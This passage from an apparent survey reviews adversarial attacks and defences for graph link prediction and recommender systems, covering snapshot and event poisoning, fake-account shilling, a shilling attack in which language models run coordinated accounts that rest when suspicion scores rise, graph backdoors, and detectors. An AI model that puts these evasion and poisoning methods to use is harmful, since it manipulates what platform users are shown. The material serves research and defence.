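- **State:** one number for each of these nodes, which mainly counts its links to others in the same group.
- **Action:** delete an edge between two well-connected nodes and add one between two poorly connected nodes, so that the total number of edges stays the same.
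- **Reward:** the fall in the model's F1 score if the number of wrong predictions rises, and a fixed penalty otherwise.

F1 combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links that the model predicts, and a perfect score is 1. The attacker needs the true next graph to calculate the reward. But Fan and colleagues trained the attack on five sequences of ten snapshots and tested it on five later ones, so the attacker only needed to know the outcomes of the earlier sequences.

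When the attack changed 2% of the edges in every snapshot, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.83 on a network of people whose wireless devices came near each other, from 0.56 to 0.46 on one of conference attendees, and from 0.65 to 0.35 on one of voles caught in the same traps. Random changes within the same two groups of nodes lowered F1 only to 0.94, 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

Li, Pang and Wang (2024) write in *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, which appeared at AAAI 2025, that the attack needs millions of queries. They limited the attacker to 3,755 or 5,000 queries per sequence, depending on the network, and to 751 or 1,000 actions per attempt. Each action adds one edge and deletes another. Since the attacker queries the model after every action, these limits allow five full attempts.

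Under these limits, Fan and colleagues' method did worse than random changes in six of nine tests. Li and colleagues found that its state barely changed from one action to the next. In one run, it ended up repeatedly trying to link the first node to itself. They blame the nearly constant state combined with the large penalties. The default penalty is 10, while a successful action earns at most 1.

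Their own method represents the graphs in more detail. It gives each node eight features. Four are random numbers, and the other four describe how many nodes can be reached from that node in a few steps. The method multiplies these features by each snapshot's current adjacency matrix, so every edge change alters the result. A recurrent network then processes the results in time order and produces the state. To save queries, one attacking program learns from ten sequences at once, with a limit of 5,000 queries per sequence and 50,000 in total.

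The table shows the F1 scores of three target models. "Contacts" is the wireless device network, and "Internet" is a network of internet traffic.

| Model | Network | Original | Random | Fan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyGCN | Contacts | 0.993 | 0.898 | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| DyGCN | Facebook | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| DyGCN | Internet | 0.899 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.857 |
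| ASTGCN | Contacts | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| ASTGCN | Facebook | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.985 | 0.901 |
| ASTGCN | Internet | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.826 | 0.802 |
| HTGN | Contacts | 0.975 | 0.808 | 0.960 | 0.742 |
| HTGN | Facebook | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.915 | 0.849 |
| HTGN | Internet | 0.867 | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.765 |

The new attack beat random changes in every test, but by only 0.003 to 0.086. Its budget was also larger than the stated percentage suggests. Li and colleagues describe 751 actions on the contact network as 2%, which is a share of all possible pairs. Adding 751 edges and deleting 751 amounts to about 12% of the edges in a typical snapshot.

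Each action makes the same two changes in every snapshot, so the attack doesn't choose when to make them. The tests were also a weak check on timing, because Li and colleagues created the Facebook and internet sequences by deleting random edges from graphs. Unlike Fan and colleagues, they trained and tested the attack on the same sequences, so computing the reward requires the attacker to know the future links that the model is meant to predict. A real attacker could perhaps use the model's original predictions instead, since these were mostly accurate.

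### Fake events that look plausible

Snapshots omit the exact time of each interaction. *Spear and Shield* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2023) attacked models that take timed events as input. Its main target, TGN, keeps a memory vector for each node and updates it whenever the node takes part in an event, so a fake event can affect predictions long afterward.

Their attack, T-SPEAR, is a poisoning attack that only adds events. To make the events harder to spot, Lee and colleagues set four rules:

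- The number of fake events can't exceed a fixed share of the real ones.
- Their times follow the same distribution as the times of real events.
- Both participants must have taken part in one of the last 1,200 events.
- No node can receive more than a set number of fake events in a short period.

For models that take snapshots as input, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models* similarly proposed limiting the changes at each time step to preserve how the graph evolves. Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) developed this approach further in *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*.

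T-SPEAR trains its own TGN as a surrogate and uses it to find pairs of recently active nodes that are unlikely to interact. Taking the lowest-scoring pairs could use the same node repeatedly, so T-SPEAR matches each node with a different partner and makes the total score as low as possible. For example, suppose Ana and Cleo score 0.05, Ana and Dan 0.10, Ben and Cleo 0.15, and Ben and Dan 0.30, while the other two pairs score much higher. The two lowest scores both involve Ana. T-SPEAR chooses Ana with Dan and Ben with Cleo, which gives the lowest total, 0.25. It then assigns the sampled times to the chosen pairs at random, so the timing is plausible but not optimised.

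Lee and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each real event, the model ranks the true link among 100 random absent ones, and scores 100 for first place, 50 for second, 33 for third, and so on. The table gives TGN's average scores when there are 30% as many fake events as real ones. The last column shows the scores with T-SHIELD, the defence from the same paper.

| Data | Original | Random events | T-SPEAR | T-SPEAR with T-SHIELD |
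|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 80.5 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 76.1 |
| Online course activity | 61.8 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 53.9 |
| Student messages | 44.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.4 |

Across four datasets and four models, T-SPEAR lowered the score by 18.9% on average, compared with 14.7% for adding random events. Linking nodes with low PageRank, which needs no surrogate model, lowered it by 16.4%, so most of the damage seems to come from the number of fake events. On Wikipedia, adding 30% more events means making about 47,000 fake edits in one month.

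During training, the T-SHIELD defence reverses T-SPEAR's approach by discarding events that the model scores as unlikely. It gradually raises the threshold as the model becomes more accurate, and also penalises sudden changes in a node's embedding. Filtering alone raised scores under T-SPEAR by 11.0% on average, compared with 11.2% for the full defence. But Lee and colleagues tuned the defence on data altered by the same two attacks they used to test it.

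T-SHIELD did much worse against LoReTTA, the attack by Pal and colleagues, which replaces real events with fake ones. With T-SHIELD, TGN scored only about 10 on Wikipedia, and Pal and colleagues report that the defence made the damage worse. In their analysis, only about 30% of the events the filters removed were fake. This suggests that T-SHIELD depends on the model scoring fake events as unlikely, although different thresholds might have helped.

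LoReTTA also shows that the timing of deleted events can matter. One version deletes events at the moments when the importance of nodes in the network shifts most. On Wikipedia, this left TGN with a score of 57 to 59, depending on how much of the training data the attacker could see. Random deletions left it at about 63, and deleting edges according to node degree left it at 61 to 67. On the student messages, the three methods did about equally well.

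### Which parts of the past an attacker can change

The attacks differ in what they assume about access to old data.

| Attack | Changes | Choice of time | Data the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | adds or deletes up to 10 links of one person | any snapshot, chosen by effect | all data and the model's weights |
| Fan and colleagues | adds and deletes edges, up to 2% per snapshot by default | separate changes in recent snapshots | snapshots and predictions |
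| Li and colleagues | adds and deletes up to 1,000 edges | same changes in every snapshot | snapshots, predictions and true future links |
| Lee and colleagues | adds events, up to 30% | random but plausible | all data, including the test period |
| Pal and colleagues | deletes and replaces events, up to 30% | fixed rules, some based on timing | training data only |

An ordinary user, unlike a dataset's publisher, usually can't change old snapshots that a site has kept. Chen and colleagues applied their attack to payments on the Ethereum blockchain, where it hid 94% of the target links with about eight changes per link. They suggest that a user could hide an upcoming payment by making transfers to certain addresses. But nobody can delete or backdate a payment on a blockchain, so the user could make only those of the attack's changes that add payments in the current month.

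Preventing an attacker from deleting events may not protect a model much. Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, poisoned training data by targeting nodes that connect communities or are gaining links quickly. On Wikipedia, their attack lowered TGN's score from 80.5 to 46.3 when it both added and deleted events, and to 52.5 when it only added them. Their comparison with T-SPEAR is less reliable because several of the scores they give for earlier attacks are identical to those of Lee and colleagues, who also added fake events to the validation and test data.

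That difference matters because TGN keeps updating its memory after training, so fake events in the test period can cause wrong predictions even if its weights are sound. Lee and colleagues' results therefore combine the effects of poisoning and evasion. To avoid this, Pal and colleagues poisoned only the training data in their own comparison.

T-SPEAR could probably be adapted to work in real time, because it chooses the two users for each fake link from those who were recently active. The attacker would have to train the surrogate on past events only and control enough accounts to create the fake links. A realistic test of a snapshot attack would let the attacker change only the latest snapshot, but none of the three snapshot attacks was tested this way. Even in their most restricted test, Fan and colleagues let the attacker change six of the ten snapshots.

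## Fake accounts in recommender systems and social networks (2016 to 2026)

Most attacks so far require editing edges between existing nodes. An outsider usually can't do that on a real site, but anyone can open new accounts and use them to rate films, buy products or follow people. Each account adds a node to the graph, and its activity adds edges. The attacker chooses this activity to try to change the predictions for real users, whose own edges stay the same.

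### Fake ratings as variables

The 2016 attack by Li and colleagues, whose gradient method Sun and colleagues later adapted to DeepWalk, targets recommenders that factorise a table of ratings. Such a recommender learns a vector u_i for each user and a vector v_j for each item, so that u_i · v_j comes close to the rating M_ij that user i gave item j. With fake users in the data, it minimises

Σ (M_ij − u_i · v_j)² + Σ (M̃_ij − ũ_i · v_j)² + a penalty on large vectors

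The first sum runs over the real ratings and the second over the fake ones. Real and fake users have separate vectors but share the item vectors, so a fake rating affects real users by changing an item's vector.

Suppose ratings run from −2 to 2, every user's vector is the number 1, and there is no penalty. An item's vector is then the average of its ratings. One fake rating of 2 raises a film's predicted rating for everyone to 0.67 if two real users rated it 0, but to only 0.01 if 200 did.

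To promote an item, the attacker chooses fake ratings M̃ to maximise the sum of the item's predicted ratings over all real users. In each round, the attack retrains the model on the real and fake ratings, calculates how a small change in each fake rating would affect the sum, adjusts the fake ratings to increase it, and clips them to the permitted range. To limit changes in all other predictions, the attacker can also subtract a penalty for those changes from the sum.

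This version optimises only the ratings and chooses at random which items each fake user rates. That makes the accounts easy to spot, because real users rate some films far more often than others. On MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, a standard statistical test distinguished the fake users from real ones. Li and colleagues therefore made a second version that favours ratings close to each item's real average. It was slightly less effective, but the same test no longer found a difference. This is weak evidence that the accounts would escape notice, because the researchers used that test to decide how closely the fake users should imitate real ones.

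### Why a higher score may achieve nothing

The sum of predicted ratings is a poor measure of how well an attack promotes an item, because a recommender shows each user only a short list. Suppose a site shows ten items and a user's tenth-ranked item scores 2.0. Raising the target item's score from 1.2 to 1.9 adds 0.7 to the sum, but the item stays off the list. Raising the score to 2.1 would put the item on the list.

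Later attacks therefore aim for the hit rate, which is the share of real users who have the target item t on their list of K recommendations:

HR@K = (1 / |U|) Σ_u 1[t is in the top K for u]

Here U is the set of real users, and the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Promoting one item to 6,000 users means attacking 6,000 pairs, each with its own threshold. An attack may also change these thresholds by pushing down items already on a user's list.

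All these pairs share the target item, so the attacker can't treat them separately. If half of the users have the vector (1, 0) and the other half have (−1, 0), moving the item towards the first group raises its score for them and lowers it equally for the second, so the attacker has to choose which users' scores to raise.

The hit rate is useless for gradient methods because it stays constant until an item crosses a threshold. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, replaced it with a smooth loss. For each item i on a user's list, they calculate

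g(s_ui − s_ut), where g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/b))

and add the results. Here s_ui is the user's score for the listed item, s_ut is the score for the target, and b controls how sharp the threshold is. With b = 0.1 in the example above, the tenth item contributes 0.9997 when the target scores 1.2, 0.73 when it scores 1.9, and 0.27 when it scores 2.1. The slope at 1.9 is nearly 600 times as steep as at 1.2, so the attack concentrates on users who almost have the target on their list.

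A common alternative treats the scores as probabilities and minimises

−Σ_u ln( e^(s_ut) / Σ_i e^(s_ui) )

This loss gives users far from the threshold almost as much weight as users near it. Its slope with respect to the target's score has size 1 − p, where p is the target's share of the total. With thousands of items, p might be 0.01 for a user who nearly has the target on their list and 0.0001 for one who never will, so the slopes are 0.99 and 0.9999. IGA's loss has a similar flaw when the attack hides many links at once.

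### Filler items and random walks

Fang and colleagues attacked a recommender that ranks items by random walks on a graph of users and items. A walker starts at a user and follows edges with probabilities proportional to the ratings. At each step, the walker returns to the user with probability α. The long-run probabilities p_u of being at each node satisfy

p_u = (1 − α) Q p_u + α e_u

where Q contains the probabilities of moving between nodes, and e_u is 1 for the user and 0 elsewhere. The site recommends the unrated items that the walker visits most.

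A fake account that rates only the target is useless here, because a walk from a real user can reach the account only through the target. The account must also rate other items, called filler items, that real users have rated. Suppose four people gave a film 5 stars and a fake account does the same. If a walker at the film doesn't return to the start, it moves to the fake account with probability 1/5. If the account gave 5 stars to the target and ten fillers, including the film, the walker then moves to the target with probability 1/11, so the whole route has a probability of 1.8%. If 99 people had given the film 5 stars, the probability would be 0.09%, although more users' walks would pass through the film.

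Adding fillers opens more routes but makes each one less likely to end at the target. This may be why extra fillers lowered the hit rate on one dataset and mostly raised it on another, a difference that Fang and colleagues left as an open question.

They add the fake accounts one at a time. For each, they let the ratings w take any value from 0 to 5 and minimise

‖w‖² + λ × the smooth loss over all real users

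The first term keeps most ratings small, and λ sets the balance. The account gives the target the highest rating and uses the items with the largest weights as fillers. It rates each filler randomly around the item's real average, which makes the account resemble more real users.

The table gives HR@10, in percent, for randomly chosen target items. In the "Random" attack, the fake accounts rate the target and ten random filler items. MovieLens has 943 users and 100,000 ratings, while Amazon Video has 5,073 users but only 48,843 ratings. In the last two rows, the attacker still designs the attack for a recommender that uses random walks, but the actual recommender uses factorisation.

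| Recommender and data | No attack | Random, 1% fake | Fang and colleagues, 1% fake | Random, 3% fake | Fang and colleagues, 3% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, MovieLens | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 1.34 |
| Random walk, Amazon Video | 0.19 | 3.77 | 6.25 | 14.56 | 18.28 |
| Factorisation, MovieLens | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.44 | 1.69 |
| Factorisation, Amazon Video | 0.01 | 41.42 | 41.58 | 57.71 | 57.67 |

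In the paper's headline result, adding 1% fake users raised an unpopular item's reach on Amazon Video from 0.01% to 5.76% of people, about 580 times as many. Fake accounts with random fillers raised it to 3.17%. Choosing fillers carefully matters more on MovieLens, where random fillers did nothing for unpopular items. But the numbers of people on MovieLens are tiny. Nine fake accounts put a random target on the lists of about six or seven people instead of two.

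The attack also worked against matrix factorisation, but no better than other fake accounts would have. On Amazon Video, randomly chosen filler items did just as well, probably because items there have fewer than five ratings on average, so 51 new top ratings outweigh the existing ones. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) introduced an attack designed for factorisation, which starts by estimating which users have the most influence on who sees the target item.

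### Poisoning graph-convolution recommenders

LightGCN, a widely used recommender, resembles a graph autoencoder without the weight matrices and ReLU. It starts with one learned vector per user and per item, repeatedly replaces each vector with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, and averages the results. A dot product then gives the score. As with DeepWalk, a new account has no vector until the owner retrains the model, so attacks with fake accounts are poisoning attacks. The attacker again faces a bi-level problem:

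minimise L_attack(R_f, θ\*) over fake profiles R_f, where θ\* minimises the training loss on the real and fake profiles together

R_f lists which items each fake account has bought or rated, and L_attack is a smooth substitute for the hit rate among real users. The attacker can open only a limited number of accounts, each interacting with a limited number of items, but there are still far too many combinations to search. If 60 accounts each interact with 38 films from a dataset of 3,232, the number of combinations has more than 5,000 digits.

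The attacker rarely knows the real model, so most gradient attacks solve this problem for a surrogate model instead. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this makes the attacks less effective. An earlier attack, RevAdv, used a factorisation model as its surrogate. It raised the hit rate by 32% when the victim used the same kind of model but by only 22% against LightGCN.

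Their own method, SharpAP, prepares for a model that differs from the surrogate. After training the surrogate, it shifts the learned parameters a short distance ε in the direction that hurts the attack most, then improves the fake profiles against the shifted model:

minimise over R_f the maximum of L_attack(R_f, θ\* + Δ) over all shifts Δ of length at most ε

The worst shift is approximately ε times the gradient divided by its length, so finding it adds little computation. Suppose one set of profiles has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate, with a gradient of length 5, and another has a loss of 1.1, with a gradient of length 1. With ε = 0.05, the worst-case losses are about 1.25 and 1.15. An ordinary attack would choose the first set, while SharpAP would choose the second.

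Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss against the real model, but they assume that the real model's parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's. This assumption is doubtful because embeddings can rotate between training runs, which changes the parameters greatly without changing any recommendation. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method works.

The table shows HR@20, in percent, for attacks on LightGCN with fake accounts equal to 1% of the real users. The attacker promotes five random items, and a hit means at least one of them is in the top-20 list. SharpAP is added to other attacks, so the last two columns show the best results without and with it.

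| Data | Real users | No attack | Random | Best without SharpAP | Best with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6,014 | 4.17 | 4.16 | 5.39 | 6.63 |
| Gowalla check-ins | 13,149 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Amazon books | 52,643 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.181 | 0.207 |

Later methods have improved considerably on the 4.34% that the 2016 attack by Li and colleagues reached on MovieLens-1M, but the absolute gains are still small. On that dataset, 60 fake accounts put a target on the lists of about 150 more people. On Amazon books, 526 accounts with up to 57 interactions each, or at most nearly 30,000 in total, reached about 26 more people.

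Obscure items were hard to promote. When Xie and colleagues chose targets from the less popular 80% of films, the best attack raised LightGCN's hit rate from 0.46% to 0.88%. For popular films, the hit rate rose from 8.13% to 13.83%. Fang and colleagues saw larger relative gains for unpopular items, but those items' hit rates started at or near zero. The example with two or 200 ratings helps explain both results. A few fake ratings easily move an obscure item's score, but the item usually starts so far down the ranking that it still misses the recommendation list.

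A surrogate of the same type as the victim isn't always best. Against LightGCN, RevAdv did better with a LightGCN surrogate, at 5.32% compared with 4.91%, but SharpAP did better with the factorisation surrogate, at 6.42% compared with 6.08%. SharpAP also worked against SGL and SimGCL, two related recommenders that learn to keep each vector similar when the graph is changed slightly (SGL) or a little noise is added to the vectors (SimGCL). The best attack raised SimGCL's hit rate from 1.52% to 2.44%, a relative gain about as large as for LightGCN.

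*IndirectAD* (2025) reduces the number of fake accounts needed by promoting the target item through a second "trigger" item that links the target to what users already like. Against a factorisation recommender on Amazon book data, fake profiles equal to 0.1% of the data gave a top-20 hit rate (HR@20) of 1.14%, while the closest comparable attack got no hits. With fake profiles at 0.05%, the hit rate fell to 0.38%.

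Hit rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use recommendation lists of different lengths. Fang and colleagues use the top 10 items, Xie and colleagues mostly use the top 20, and *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025), which tests LightGCN and four variants of it, uses the top 50.

### Accounts run by language models

In most of these attacks, a program writes all the fake profiles in advance. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead had large language models run the accounts over 18 rounds. Their system, AGAS, needs no access to the recommender's internals. It measures its progress by the target item's position in the recommendations shown to its own accounts, usually ones that haven't rated the item.

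A coordinating model gives each fake account one of four roles in every round. Some accounts look for useful items, some rate ordinary items as cover, some promote the target, and the rest do nothing. Accounts that look suspicious rest while others take over. For example, AGAS calculates a suspicion score for each account from how often it gives extreme ratings, whether it has rated the target highly, and how much its choices overlap with the other accounts'. An account that gives extreme ratings half the time, has promoted the target and shares a fifth of its items with the others gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 out of 1.

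The first rounds also test what kind of recommender the site uses. If rating the target improves its position, AGAS treats the site as using factorisation or a similar method. Otherwise, it treats the recommender as graph-based and looks for "bridge items" that the target's real users have also rated. Like Fang and colleagues' fillers, these items create short paths from real users to the target.

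The table shows HR@10 for unpopular targets, in percent, for the same factorisation recommender on three datasets.

| Data | No attack | Best earlier attack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.18 | 1.36 | 4.00 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.04 | 0.58 | 1.61 |
| Netflix | 0.06 | 0.63 | 1.82 |

All the attacks used the same number of fake accounts. In a separate test, hit rates kept rising as fake accounts grew from 0.5% to 3% of users. Nguyen and colleagues report that AGAS also outperformed the other attacks on every graph-based recommender they tested, including LightGCN. An earlier attack with language models, AgentSA, raised LightGCN's hit rate on MovieLens-100K from 0.24% to 1.42%.

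AGAS took about 24 minutes to get a target into the top ten. Its results depend on the quality of the language model. In one comparison, its hit rate was 4.15% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.24% with Gemma 2 2B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

### Detecting the fake accounts

A site can try to find the fake accounts and remove them before training. Fang and colleagues built a detector that uses features such as how much a user's ratings differ from the average ratings of the same items. They trained it on 150 real users and 150 fake ones from the same attack, which gives the site an unrealistic advantage.

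With 1% fake accounts, the detector missed 39% of them on MovieLens and 22% on Amazon Video. Removing the accounts it flagged lowered the hit rate from 0.69% to 0.24% on MovieLens and from 6.25% to 1.97% on Amazon Video. But it also flagged 5% of the real users on MovieLens and 7% on Amazon Video. That means removing about 45 real users to catch five or six fake accounts on MovieLens, and about 370 to catch 40 on Amazon Video.

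Newer attacks are harder to detect. Xie and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns across accounts using principal component analysis, which summarises data in a few dimensions. Removing the accounts it flagged reduced HR@10 for RevAdv with SharpAP on LightGCN only from 2.59% to 2.41%. In their plots, RevAdv's fake users form tight clusters while SharpAP's are scattered among real ones, which may explain the small drop.

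Nguyen and colleagues tested five detectors, two of which look for groups of accounts that act together. On MovieLens-100K, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.33 to 0.35 against the AGAS attack and 0.71 to 0.93 against three earlier attacks.

Despite these scores, AGAS accounts must still differ from real ones in some measurable way. The detectors classified only 36% to 40% of accounts correctly, which is worse than random guessing, so reversing every answer would make them right at least 60% of the time. A detector trained on AGAS might do much better, and *TH-GNN* (2026) already proposes a detector for accounts run by language models.

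The high share of fake accounts in these tests also makes the detectors look better. The published scores imply that the share was roughly a third to a half. On a site where 1% of accounts are fake, even a detector with a low error rate would flag mostly real people.

### Winning one recommendation in a social network

An attacker promoting a product wants to reach as many users as possible, but an attacker on a social network may care about a single person. Trappolini, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, consider someone who wants a site to recommend their account to an influencer. The network is directed, as on Twitter, where users can follow someone without that person's consent. In this white-box evasion attack, the attacker can open new accounts and choose whom all their accounts follow.

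This setting is simpler than the pair attacks on friendship graphs, where an attacker could change a stranger's embedding by befriending the stranger's friends. Here, the victim's embedding depends on the accounts the victim follows and the accounts those accounts follow. The attacker controls none of these, so the attack changes only the attacker's own embedding. The problem is therefore close to attacking a single node, except that the goal depends on where the victim's embedding lies.

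Earlier attacks have a fixed budget and normally spend all of it. This one, called SAVAGE, puts the cost in the loss:

L = −ln s + β × (number of changed edges) + γ × (number of new accounts)

where s is the predicted probability that the victim will follow the attacker. Suppose γ is 0.1 and edges are free. A new account that raises s from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the first term by 0.18, so it is worth opening. One that raises s from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers it by only 0.05, so it isn't. To use gradients, SAVAGE lets each possible edge change take any value between −1 and 1, then adds the edges that end at 0.5 or above and deletes those at −0.5 or below.

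The table shows the share of successful attacks and the average number of new accounts. The adapted gradient attack is a version of IGA that can also use new accounts.

| Network | SAVAGE | SAVAGE without cost terms | Adapted gradient attack | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 75%, 58 accounts | 95%, 95 accounts | 60%, 100 accounts | 10%, 75 accounts |
| Google Plus | 80%, 36 accounts | 93%, 47 accounts | 23%, 50 accounts | 0%, 37 accounts |
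| Citations | 85%, 13 accounts | 85%, 38 accounts | 90%, 50 accounts | 0%, 39 accounts |

With the cost terms, the attack needs many fewer fake accounts but sometimes succeeds less often. Small differences mean little because each network has only about 20 pairs. Even an attacker who knows the whole model needs 58 fake accounts on Twitter to get one recommendation.

The attack counts as successful if the predicted probability is above 0.6, which doesn't guarantee the attacker a place on the victim's list of suggestions. If the tenth suggestion has a probability of 0.9, the attacker needs a higher one to make the top ten. The transfer results have the same problem. After the attack, the common-neighbours score was 70 times as high on average and Adamic–Adar 61 times as high, but these scores started very low because all the pairs were far apart. Trappolini and colleagues don't report whether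 the attacker would have reached the top of anyone's list.

### When the site suggests the fake friend

A fake account can't befriend a victim without the victim's consent. *LiSA* (Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka, 2025) gets around this by using the site's own link recommender. The attacker adds five fake accounts that are connected only to one another. If the site suggests one to the victim and the victim accepts, the new link changes the victim's embedding, and a second model then gives the victim the wrong label. A social network, for example, could then show the victim the wrong advertisements.

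The two goals conflict. The link recommender suggests accounts with embeddings similar to the victim's, but an account that closely resembles the victim won't change the label. The attack therefore minimises

L = L_label + α L_link

where L_link is low when the recommender predicts links between the victim and the fake accounts, and L_label is low when the classifier assigns the victim's second most likely class. The attacker trains a graph autoencoder and a GCN as surrogates, and alternates between updating the fake accounts' features and the links among them.

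The table shows results for 1,000 victims per network when the site uses the same types of model as the attacker. The last column shows the results when the attacker can directly link one fake account to each victim.

| Network | Mislabelled before | Linked to a fake account | Mislabelled after | Mislabelled with a direct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.7% | 52.3% | 48.6% | 61.2% |
| PubMed | 21.6% | 82.3% | 68.5% | 67.5% |
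| Facebook pages | 11.7% | 50.4% | 48.0% | 71.4% |
| Amazon photo products | 7.7% | 31.0% | 30.4% | 39.8% |

The attack also transferred to other models. When the site used a variational autoencoder and GraphSAGE, a different type of classifier, the share of mislabelled victims on Cora rose from 21.4% to 55.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack with each of the two surrogates alone. Using only the classifier, the attack linked no victims to fake accounts. It did form links when it used only the link predictor, but the labels barely changed. Fake accounts designed for one task were nearly useless for the other, which is some of the clearest evidence that an attack on node labels can't replace an attack on links.

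The attack depends on features, such as profile details or the words in a paper. Optimising only the links among the fake accounts had no effect. This makes sense because an isolated group has no neighbours in common with outside accounts and no path to them, so common neighbours, Katz and similar indices would score any link between the two as zero. A recommender that relied mainly on mutual friends would probably never suggest these accounts.

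The results also assume that victims accept all of their top three suggestions. If people accepted only a tenth of them, the increase of 30 percentage points on Cora would shrink to roughly 3. Zhang and colleagues compare their attack with direct friend requests, which they assume succeed 10% of the time and which caused 25.9% of victims to be mislabelled. They don't apply the same acceptance rate to the recommender's suggestions.

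### Backdoors and live platforms

Fake nodes can also serve as the planted pattern in a backdoor attack on a link predictor. In *Link-Backdoor* (2022), the attacker adds several nodes that form a small subgraph with the target pair and uses gradients to choose their links and features. The model learns to give the attacker's chosen answer, linked or not linked, whenever this subgraph is present. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (2024) uses a single node as the pattern, which makes the model predict a link between two unlinked nodes. A backdoor is harder to notice than ordinary promotion because the predictions change only when the pattern is present. But the attacker must get the pattern into the training data and later place it near the target pair.

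The hit rates and success rates in this section come from public datasets and models that the researchers trained themselves, not from live platforms. Fang and colleagues list tests on real recommenders as future work. They describe an earlier attack, by Xing and colleagues in 2013, that worked on YouTube, Amazon and Google search. It exploited a web security flaw, rather than fake accounts, to add entries to a real user's browsing history, which changed what the site showed that user. The attack is difficult to carry out on many people at once.

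A real platform would also make the accounts harder to open. Sites look for many registrations from the same internet address, so attackers spread them across hijacked computers. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that half of such computers run fewer than ten fake accounts each. At ten per computer, an attacker would need more than 50 computers to run the 526 accounts in the Amazon books test. The site could still remove some of those accounts before it next retrained its model.

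## Defences and tests of robustness (2019 to 2026)

### Verifying a few edges in advance

One way to defend a link predictor is to protect its data without changing the predictor itself. Zhou and colleagues, who had earlier worked out the best deletions for hiding a link, studied this defence in 2019. As in their earlier model, the analyst builds a graph by asking about pairs of people, and the attacker hides some of its edges, perhaps by intimidating witnesses. In the 2019 model, the analyst can also verify a limited number of answers by other means, such as monitoring communications, and the attacker can't change those answers.

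The result is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it:

1. The analyst chooses which answers to verify, without knowing which link the attacker wants to hide or exactly what the network looks like.
2. The attacker, who knows both, deletes unverified edges to make the target pair's score as low as possible.
3. The analyst predicts a link for every pair whose score reaches a threshold, and pays a penalty that depends on how wrong each score is.

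An attack can help the analyst by lowering the score of a pair that has no link, since the analyst cares about many pairs and not just the one that matters to the attacker.

Finding the best deletions for one pair was easy under a local index, but in this game it is NP-hard. The game assumes that an attacker with several equally good options picks the one that harms the analyst least. Suppose Ana and Cleo have many friends in common. The attacker can hide their link by cutting each of those friends off from either Ana or Cleo. Two friends who both lose Ana still share Cleo, so their common-neighbours score is 1, but the score is 0 if one loses Ana and the other loses Cleo. If the analyst is checking pairs of these friends who have no link, the least harmful choice separates as many of those pairs as possible, which is the NP-hard maximum cut problem. The difficulty comes from the assumption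 about ties, since an attacker who wanted to do the most harm in this example could cut all the shared friends off from Ana.

To get a practical method, Zhou and colleagues assume that each deletion does a fixed amount of damage, whatever else the attacker deletes. Suppose cutting a shared friend off from Ana does 2 units of damage and cutting that friend off from Cleo does 5. With neither edge verified, the analyst loses 2. Verifying only the first edge makes the attacker delete the second, and the loss rises to 5. Verifying only the second changes nothing, so the analyst has to verify both. The simpler of their two algorithms scores both edges by the smaller damage, adds up the scores over 4,000 simulated cases, and verifies the edges with the highest totals. It did nearly as well as an algorithm that solves the whole allocation as an integer program.

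Attacks on randomly chosen people barely affected the analyst. The damage was greatest when the analyst was investigating ten well-connected people and the attacker wanted to hide a link between two of them. The analyst's total loss then rose by 5% to 24%, depending on the index and the network. About 5,000 answers could be verified. On an artificial network of 500 people, verifying 100 answers prevented almost 60% of the damage under the common neighbours index, and verifying 500 prevented about 80%. Verifying even 20% of all answers at random had virtually no effect.

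The attack in this test adapts to the defence, because the attacker sees the verified answers first. The defence also limited the damage from two cruder attacks, one of which deletes edges at random. But none of the three attacks is designed to choose, among equally good deletions, the ones that hurt the analyst most. The percentages cover all 45 pairs under investigation, so they don't show how often the hidden link was found.

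### Measuring the effect of a single edge

An analyst who wants to protect the most important edges of an embedding model needs to know how much each one matters. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*, measured this for Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), which places linked nodes close together and calculates the probability of a link from the distance between two nodes. They flip one edge, retrain the model, and compare every pair's link probability before the flip (p) and after it (q):

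s(i, j) = Σ [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

Here (i, j) is the flipped pair, and the sum runs over all pairs in the graph. A pair whose prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.02 to the total, while one whose prediction rises from 0.01 to 0.11 adds 0.08, so the measure gives more weight to changes in predictions that were almost certain.

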